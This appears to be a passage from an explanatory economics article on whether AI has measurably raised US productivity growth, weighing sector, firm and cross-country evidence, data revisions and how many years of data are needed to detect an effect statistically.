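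The AI boom appears to be straining supply. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, find that it has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other goods that data centres need. Software prices have also risen, and the combined effect was large enough to raise headline inflation. If these higher prices lead other buyers to postpone purchases, AI contributes less to GDP than its share of spending suggests.

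The spending has an even weaker link to productivity. Building a data centre adds to output but also to hours worked, so output per hour changes little unless the builders produce much more or less per hour than the average worker. A boom can raise measured productivity for a while by keeping workers busy, but a lasting gain depends on how people use the computing power.

### Do the heaviest users gain most?

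If AI were already raising productivity, growth should have picked up most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson tested this in the August 2026 paper. For each sector, he compared the change in its contribution to US productivity growth from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the share of its companies that had adopted AI by 2025, giving larger employers more weight.

Sectors that used more AI saw a larger pickup on average. But the relationship was weak, and with so few sectors it could easily be due to chance.

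The relationship between AI use and faster productivity growth is weak in large part because of retail, where productivity growth picked up strongly even though few companies use AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson presents this result only as an experiment, and says that ignoring retail puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice".

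There is no good reason to leave retail out of the comparison. According to BLS's *Productivity* page, retail was one of the two industries that led TFP growth in 2024, and its labour productivity rose another 2.9 percent in 2025 as shops sold more with fewer hours of work. So one of the largest US employers has become much more productive without much help from AI, at least by the Census Bureau's measure of AI use. Whatever helped retail may also have helped other sectors, including some that use a lot of AI. A fair test that dropped retail would also have to drop the sector that most strengthens the relationship between AI use and productivity growth.

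Another problem is that Syverson calculates each sector's contribution by weighting its productivity growth by its share of hours worked rather than its share of value added. This gives too little weight to productivity pickups and slowdowns in information, finance and professional services, the sectors that use the most AI.

Timing also limits the test, because half of the period from 2019 to 2025 had passed before ChatGPT became widely available. Companies that adopted AI early also tend to be those already good with computers. Even a strong relationship might therefore reflect cloud software or remote work rather than AI.

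Shops and factories, whose output is fairly easy to measure, also show little sign of a broad AI acceleration that the statistics could have missed in other sectors. Shops have become more productive, but AI is an unlikely cause. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.5 percent a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, up from 0.1 percent in the previous business cycle but far below its long-run average of 2.1 percent. In 2025, productivity rose in 39 of the 80 manufacturing industries that BLS covers.

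### A very good year for information companies

The strongest sign of an AI effect is in the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications, broadcasting and data centres. Its real output per worker rose 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026).

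The sector has only 1.8 percent of US employment, which makes it sound too small to matter. But the data behind the comparison show that the average information worker produced about four times as much as the average American worker in early 2024. The sector therefore accounts for about 7 percent of real GDP, and multiplying that share by its growth gives its contribution:

0.07 × 13.7 ≈ 0.96 percentage points

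A sector with less than 2 percent of workers accounted for almost half of the year's 2.2 percent gain, so output per worker in the rest of the economy must have grown by only about 1.3 percent.

The 7 percent weight is probably a little too high. It is based on prices from an earlier year, and software and communications prices have since fallen relative to most others. The table shows how much the weight matters. The middle column applies the same weights to the sector's average growth since 2010, 7.68 percent a year.

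| Weight given to the information sector | Contribution in the latest year (points) | Contribution at its average growth (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8%, its share of employment | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 5%, a cautious share of value added | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 7%, its share of real GDP | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

More than half of the contribution is thus growth the sector had in an average year long before generative AI. The remaining 0.3 to 0.4 points are above that average. If AI caused all of this extra growth and it continued for ten years, it would add 3 to 4 percent to national output per worker, with no contribution from teaching, cleaning or even banking.

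A single year is too short to expect that, and the figures don't separate companies that use AI from companies that sell it. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Data centres also employ very few people, so when one rents out another billion dollars' worth of servers, the sector's output per worker rises sharply even if every employee works as before. Most of that increase would be capital deepening (more capital per worker), so the sector's total factor productivity, which accounts for capital as well as labour, would be a better test.

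Carollo and colleagues think software may have become more expensive partly because it now includes AI features. If so, the deflator may understate the sector's growth. The St. Louis Fed claims only that early gains from AI seem possible.

### Four readings of the same figures

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far and that the recent pickup comes mostly from causes that were at work before generative AI spread. But they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may rise further over the next several years as companies learn to use it. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't include the strong third quarter.

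A rough calculation supports their view of the past. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people did about 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026. By the formula in their paper, with labour receiving 60 percent of income, the saving that would explain all of the extra 2.4 percent of TFP is

0.024 ÷ (0.6 × 0.014) ≈ 2.9 in logarithms

For AI to account for the extra TFP, people would have to get about 17 times as much done when using it. Field trials and company data suggest a figure of about 1.4 to 1.6. Even if people used AI for three times as much work as Korinek and colleagues think, they would need to get about 2.6 times as much done. The extra TFP had also built up by 2025, when people used AI less than in mid-2026.

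In the Yicai interview, Furman said AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. That is about an eighth of the 4 percent by which productivity exceeds its old trend, and slightly more than the 0.25 to 0.4 percent gain the formula gives for mid-2026. Furman still sees AI mainly as a source of demand, because data centres have pushed up prices and employment. But he expects it to help raise annual productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent, well below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

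Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, sees no AI effect in the figures. In the same July article, he says that the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP has been falling in 2026, meaning that the same workers with the same equipment have been producing less.

The first part is hard to reconcile with the official estimates, which show TFP growth of 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. A measure that adjusts for how hard firms use their workers and machines could give a lower figure, but it would have to remove at least half of the 2024 growth to match the 2010s average.

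The claim about 2026 was reasonable when Mihov made it. Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.8 percent in the first quarter. If additional capital and skills again contributed about 1.3 points, as they had in 2025, TFP was falling at a rate of about 0.5 percent. But according to Reuters, productivity growth was 2.1 percent in the second quarter and 4.9 percent in the third. Average growth over the three quarters was 2.6 percent, which by the same calculation implies TFP growth of about 1.3 percent a year. The estimate went from a decline to fairly rapid growth with only two more quarters of data, so neither figure deserves much weight.

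The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* gives a more hopeful account, describing a revival of US productivity growth after an unstable start to 2025. Part of its evidence is that productivity at non-financial corporations rose at an annual rate of 5.4 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Growth in this group slowed to 1.4 percent in the following quarter, but over the year to mid-2026 it was still 3.1 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for all nonfarm businesses. These figures are good evidence that many companies are doing well, but they provide little information about AI, particularly since the group leaves out banks and insurers, which use AI heavily.

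In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2026) accepts Carollo and colleagues' conclusion that AI has played little or no part in the pickup. He expects AI to contribute later and thinks businesses will then be eager to talk about it.

The disagreement matters for interest rates. If AI lets the economy produce more, a central bank can allow faster growth without causing inflation. Mihov thinks Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, has put too much faith in this possibility. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), the president of the San Francisco Fed, regards AI's effect on productivity as still uncertain and wants policymakers to look for early signs in official data and individual businesses.

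A contribution like Furman's half a point is the most plausible on the evidence so far, because it fits the estimates of how much people use AI and how much time it saves them. Larger contributions would require far more use or far larger time savings. Zero is also possible, because workers may not have turned the saved time into extra output, or companies may have spent it on reorganisation that the national accounts don't measure.

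### The euro area and the UK

Output per hour barely grew in the euro area or the UK in 2023 and 2024, while US businesses had some of their best years for productivity growth since the 2000s. European companies can use the same AI models as American ones, so if access to these models had caused most of the US pickup, productivity growth should have risen in Europe too.

Europe had problems that could have hidden a productivity gain. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised its energy prices much more than America's, and many companies kept staff they didn't fully need while demand was weak. Output per hour falls when staff have less work and rises in busy years.

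US companies may also have adopted AI faster. Suppose AI is half as widely used in Europe as in the United States but works equally well. If AI had caused the entire US pickup of 0.7 points a year, Europe should have gained about 0.35 points a year, or 1.4 percent over four years. High energy prices could have offset a gain that large, but they would have had to do so in many industries that use little energy, such as law and software.

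The comparison is therefore evidence against AI as the main cause of the US pickup and in favour of causes specific to the United States, such as the surge in new businesses that Syverson mentions. It cannot show whether AI made a small contribution. If AI had added half a percent to US productivity since 2019 and a quarter of a percent to Europe's, the difference would be far too small to separate from the effects of everything else that happened to the two economies.

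## How large an effect must be before it can be detected

Output per hour in US private businesses grew by 3.3 percent in 2010 and fell by 0.2 percent in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. Technology can't have changed that much in a year. An AI gain of 3 percent over a decade adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, less than a tenth of the 3.5-point swing between those two years, so economists could easily mistake it for ordinary variation.

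Economists can't observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Recent growth is a pickup compared with the 2010s but not unusual compared with the postwar average. If an ageing workforce would otherwise have pushed growth below both rates, AI could be contributing more than either comparison suggests.

### First estimates and revisions

Productivity estimates can change after publication. Quartz (2026) reported that BLS had cut its estimate of productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. BLS lowered its estimate of output growth from 1.5 to 1.0 percent but left growth in hours at 0.7 percent, so productivity growth fell by the same 0.5 percentage points as output growth.

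The previous quarter's growth estimate fell even further. BLS lowered it from 2.8 percent to 1.8 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much Less Than Previously Estimated In Q4* (2026), and it was 1.6 percent by the time of the Quartz article. The estimates for the next two quarters were revised upward, as BLS's November release and Reuters show.

| Quarter | First estimate of productivity growth (annual rate) | Later estimates |
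|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

Because these are annual rates, the 1.3-point revision to the third quarter raised the level of productivity by only about 0.3 percent. But a 3 percent gain spread over ten years would take a whole year to add that much.

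*Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2016) gives two reasons why early productivity figures are less reliable than those for output or employment. Firms usually add workers when they produce more, so productivity growth varies less than output growth, and an error of a given size is larger relative to that variation. Revisions to output and to inputs also don't move together closely enough to cancel out.

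Annual figures are steadier, but they are also revised. In November, BLS raised its estimates of productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points for both 2024 and 2025. It cut its 2025 estimate for non-financial corporations from 2.9 to 2.1 percent. The earlier figures showed productivity growing much faster at these companies than at nonfarm businesses as a whole, but the revised figures show it growing slightly more slowly.

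### How many years it takes

Suppose an economist knows that, without AI, productivity growth would average 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Growth would then be between 0.7 and 3.3 percent in about two thirds of years. Good and bad years partly offset each other, so average growth over n years has a smaller standard deviation of 1.3 ÷ √n points.

The economist wants no more than a 5 percent chance of announcing an effect when AI has done nothing. That requires average growth to exceed 2 percent by at least 1.65 of these smaller standard deviations. The economist also wants an 80 percent chance of noticing an effect that is real, so the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, or 2.49 in total. Rearranging gives

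years needed ≈ (2.49 × yearly noise ÷ effect)²

With noise of 1.3 points, an effect of 1 point a year takes about 10 years to detect. Halving the effect quadruples the wait, so an effect of half a point takes about 42 years, while one of 2 points takes about 3.

The figure of 1.3 is close to the actual variation. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual series, the standard deviation of growth was 1.27 points from 1988 to 2019 and 1.45 points from 1988 to 2024, which includes the pandemic. With the higher figure, a 1-point effect takes 13 years to detect and a half-point effect takes 52.

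Growth was much steadier between 2011 and 2019, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If it stayed that steady, economists could detect a 1-point effect in 3 years and a half-point effect in about 11. But they can't count on a decade without a recession or another pandemic.

Business cycles also make growth in neighbouring years similar. From 1988 to 2019, the correlation between one year's growth and the next was about 0.38, partly because of the long boom that began in the mid-1990s. With a correlation that high, ten years of data are about as informative as five independent years, so detecting an effect takes roughly twice as long.

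An uncertain baseline can make small effects impossible to detect. If the economist estimates growth without AI from the average of the 32 years up to 2019, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, which doesn't shrink as new data arrive. An effect smaller than about 0.57 points (2.49 × 0.23) then won't meet the standard however long the economist waits.

| Effect on annual growth | Known baseline, independent years | Known baseline, neighbouring years correlated | Baseline estimated from 32 years, independent years |
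|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 116 years | about 255 years | never |
| 0.5 points | 42 years | about 90 years | never |
| 1 point | 10 years | about 22 years | 16 years |
| 2 points | 3 years | about 5 years | 3 years |

A test can detect a gain early by luck. If the baseline is known and the years are independent, an economist would have an 18 percent chance of detecting a 3 percent gain spread over ten years by the end of that decade. The chance would be 38 percent if the whole gain arrived within three years and the economist knew which three to examine.

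Productivity grew about 0.7 points a year faster in the six years to 2025 than in 2007–19. With noise of 1.3 points, a six-year average must exceed the baseline by almost 0.9 points to pass the same test, so this pickup falls short. It would pass easily if noise were as low as in the 2010s. Even then, the test would show only that growth had risen, and something other than AI could have raised it.

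Most of the forecasts described earlier are too small to detect soon. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would take more than 2,000 years to detect. The top of Filippucci and colleagues' 2024 range, 0.6 points, would take about 29 years, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points about 23. These forecasts are for TFP. Once investment had caught up, Aghion and Bunel's figure would imply about 1.13 points of labour productivity growth, which would take 8 years to detect.

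If most of the gain from AI comes late, it could go unnoticed for years and then become obvious. In the substantial scenario by Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 5.4 percent in the final year, compared with 2 percent without AI. GDP growth varies more than productivity growth, but a gap of 3.4 points would stand out within a year or two.

### What forecasters expect to see

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public about the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected annual GDP growth of about 2.5 percent by 2030. Government agencies and private forecasters typically assume 2.0 percent over the medium run.

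If AI accounted for that whole half-point difference, detecting its effect would take about 42 years, even with a known baseline. But respondents were forecasting growth from all causes, and 2.5 percent is barely above the 2.4 percent average for the five years to 2025. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that they expect AI to raise growth by half a point.

The survey also asked about a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. There would then be much less reason to expect cleaning to change slowly. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent a year in 2025–29 and 3.5 percent in 2045–49. AI experts expected 5.3 percent in the later period.

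The rapid scenario raises economists' forecast for 2045–49 by 1 point and AI experts' by 2.3 points, compared with their forecasts when no scenario is specified. A 1-point effect would take about ten years to detect, and a 2.3-point effect about two. So if the economists are right, AI could outperform people at most work for a decade before the effect was clear in the productivity statistics.

Economists were also very uncertain about growth in either case. Combining their individual forecasts gives an 80 percent range of 0.7 to 4.6 percent a year to 2030, and 1.2 to 6.4 percent in the rapid scenario. Growth of 3 or 4 percent would fall within both ranges.

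The Forecasting Research Institute's study summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), lists the reasons economists gave for expecting modest growth. Some thought human labour would remain a bottleneck in many sectors. Others pointed to the decades earlier inventions took to affect productivity, or to shortages of power and chips.

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. Cunningham had argued the opposite. If Karger and colleagues are right, better AI models alone won't settle the disagreement, and economists will have to wait for data on output.

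### How long economists took in the past

Economists took years to recognise the two largest changes in US productivity growth since the Second World War. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that official bodies and professional forecasters published at the time. In 1970, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, put long-run productivity growth at 2.8 percent a year. It lowered this to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979, about the rate economists later estimated for the decade.

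The acceleration of the 1990s began around 1995, but forecasts of long-run growth hardly moved until 1999.

| Forecast of long-run productivity growth (% a year) | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

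Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced these forecasts very well. Under this rule, forecasters move their estimate of trend growth about 11.5 percent of the way toward actual growth each year, so they need almost six years to recognise half of a lasting change. If AI added 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, they would raise their estimate by only 0.14 points after five years.

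Revising the estimated trend slowly is sensible when most surprises are temporary. The best speed depends on how often the trend changes, which is hard to estimate. Edge and colleagues also considered rates of 8 and 22 percent, at which recognising half of a change would take about eight and three years, respectively.

Formal tests for a break in the trend haven't been much faster. They compare growth before and after many possible dates to see whether any difference is larger than chance would explain. Testing many dates makes a large difference more likely to turn up by chance, so the evidence has to be stronger than for a single date chosen in advance.

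Using data for nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2003, Edge and colleagues got a p-value of about 10 percent, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the trend had never changed. The usual standard is 5 percent or less. For a broader series that includes farms, the p-value was about 1 percent. So even with half a century of data and the benefit of hindsight, the result met the usual standard only when the series included farms.

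A break can be easier to detect in a narrower series. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, tested productivity in durable-goods manufacturing, which includes computers, and found strong evidence of a break in the 1990s. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, checked this result because the test finds breaks too readily near the end of the data. Correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.16 percent to about 1 percent, which is still convincing. But Hansen's tests found no sign of the slowdown in the early 1970s.

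Van Norden also simulated how quickly a test designed for recent breaks would detect changes in Canadian productivity growth, which averaged 1.4 percent a year. After five years, the test detected a 0.7 percentage point rise in 40 to 50 percent of cases and a doubling to 2.8 percent in about 90 percent. These results are optimistic because the simulated economist always tested the correct date.

Apparent breaks can also disappear. Canadian data suggested a change in 1999 until statisticians revised GDP in May 2002, which removed all the evidence. Van Norden describes a US model whose estimate for early 2006 changed even more. In September 2006, the estimated chance that the country was in a period of slow growth was well under 10 percent. By December 2008, the estimate for the same quarter was over 95 percent, and 15 months later it was below 60 percent.

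*Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) finds that estimates of the US trend change mostly because later years alter how economists interpret earlier ones, and less because the data are revised. For example, the Congressional Budget Office first estimated underlying TFP growth in 2010 at 1.2 percent, then in 2021 raised that estimate to about 3 percent. The official figure for actual TFP growth in 2010 had stayed around 3 percent, but the office had changed its view of how much of that growth was a temporary recovery from the recession.

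An economist looking at the strong third quarter of 2026 faces the same difficulty, because whether it is part of a new trend or a short burst will depend partly on growth in 2027 and 2028.

### Comparisons that could show an effect sooner

Comparing industries can shorten the time needed to detect an effect, because a recession or a fall in interest rates affects many industries at once and much of its effect cancels out in the comparison. Suppose there are 60 industries, half of which use AI heavily, and each industry's growth varies by 4 points a year for reasons specific to that industry. The difference in average growth between the two halves then varies by only about 1 point a year.

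The effect is also larger in the industries that use AI. If a national gain of 0.3 points a year came entirely from industries with 23 percent of GDP, those industries would gain about 1.3 points a year. The formula then gives a wait of about 4 years to detect the gain, instead of 116. Syverson compared too few sectors to detect such a gain reliably, and one unusual sector could change the result.

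A comparison of industries measures only the difference between them, so it misses any gain they share. Suppose AI raises productivity by 2 percent in the industries that use it, which make up 30 percent of the economy. The other industries gain 1 percent by copying methods that the users worked out with AI. The comparison finds a difference of 1 percent. A researcher who multiplies this by the users' share would report a national gain of 0.3 percent, when the true gain is 1.3 percent:

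(0.30 × 2) + (0.70 × 1) = 1.3

The comparison can also count a benefit as a loss. If former office workers take jobs in childcare, a study that compares output in offices and nurseries would subtract the extra childcare from AI's effect instead of adding it.

Data on individual firms offer thousands of comparisons instead of dozens, and researchers can compare firms in the same industry and town. Just two years after ChatGPT appeared, the Danish payroll records were precise enough to rule out average effects on pay of more than 2 percent. But if employers have to match each other's wages, AI could raise everyone's pay and there would still be no difference between users and non-users.

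Spillovers between firms can also make the gain look too large. Suppose two translation agencies have equal staff and sales of $100 each, and one adopts AI and takes $5 of business from the other. The adopter's sales per employee are then over 10 percent higher than its rival's, but the agencies' combined sales haven't changed.

Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and well-run firms may both adopt earlier and grow faster. Comparing each firm with its own past helps, but a firm may adopt AI because it is already expanding. A better study would offer AI or training to randomly chosen firms and follow their accounts for several years. It would have to cover the whole J-curve, since adopters may at first look less productive than they are.

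Evidence on young workers shows why it matters whether researchers measure exposure to AI or use of it. According to Karger and colleagues, one US study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was largely unrelated to which firms had adopted AI. Something else that affected the same occupations may have caused it, or firms may have hired fewer young people because of AI they didn't yet use.

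Comparing countries captures spillovers between firms and industries within each country, but few countries have good data. Suppose AI adds 1 point to US growth and half a point to Europe's, and each has independent yearly noise of 1.3 points. The difference is half a point, with noise of about 1.8 points, so detecting it would take 84 years, compared with 10 for the US effect alone. The comparison becomes useful if it includes many countries, or if the countries share most of their booms and recessions.

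Comparing growth between countries also misses benefits that cross borders. European firms use American AI models, and American firms may learn from what Europeans do with them. If AI raised growth equally everywhere, the comparison would show no effect.

Falling prices for services such as translation, bookkeeping and routine legal work may be the earliest sign of large gains. If AI cuts the cost of drafting a contract by a fifth and law firms compete for clients, the price of a contract should fall relative to wages. A fall that large within a few years would be much easier to detect than an extra 0.3 points of GDP growth. Economists could then weight the fall by the service's share of GDP to estimate the national gain.

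Prices would not reflect improvements in quality or savings that firms kept as profit. Prices can also fall because demand is weak or firms send work abroad, so researchers would need to check whether prices fell most for the tasks that firms do with AI. They would also need prices for finished contracts or translations rather than hourly rates.

Researchers may be able to recover part of the spillovers by comparing regions instead of firms. If firms that use AI take customers from other firms in the same city, or train workers whom those firms later hire, the effect appears in the city's total output. But a cheaper online service sold across the country would benefit every city, including those where few firms use AI, so comparing cities would miss that benefit.
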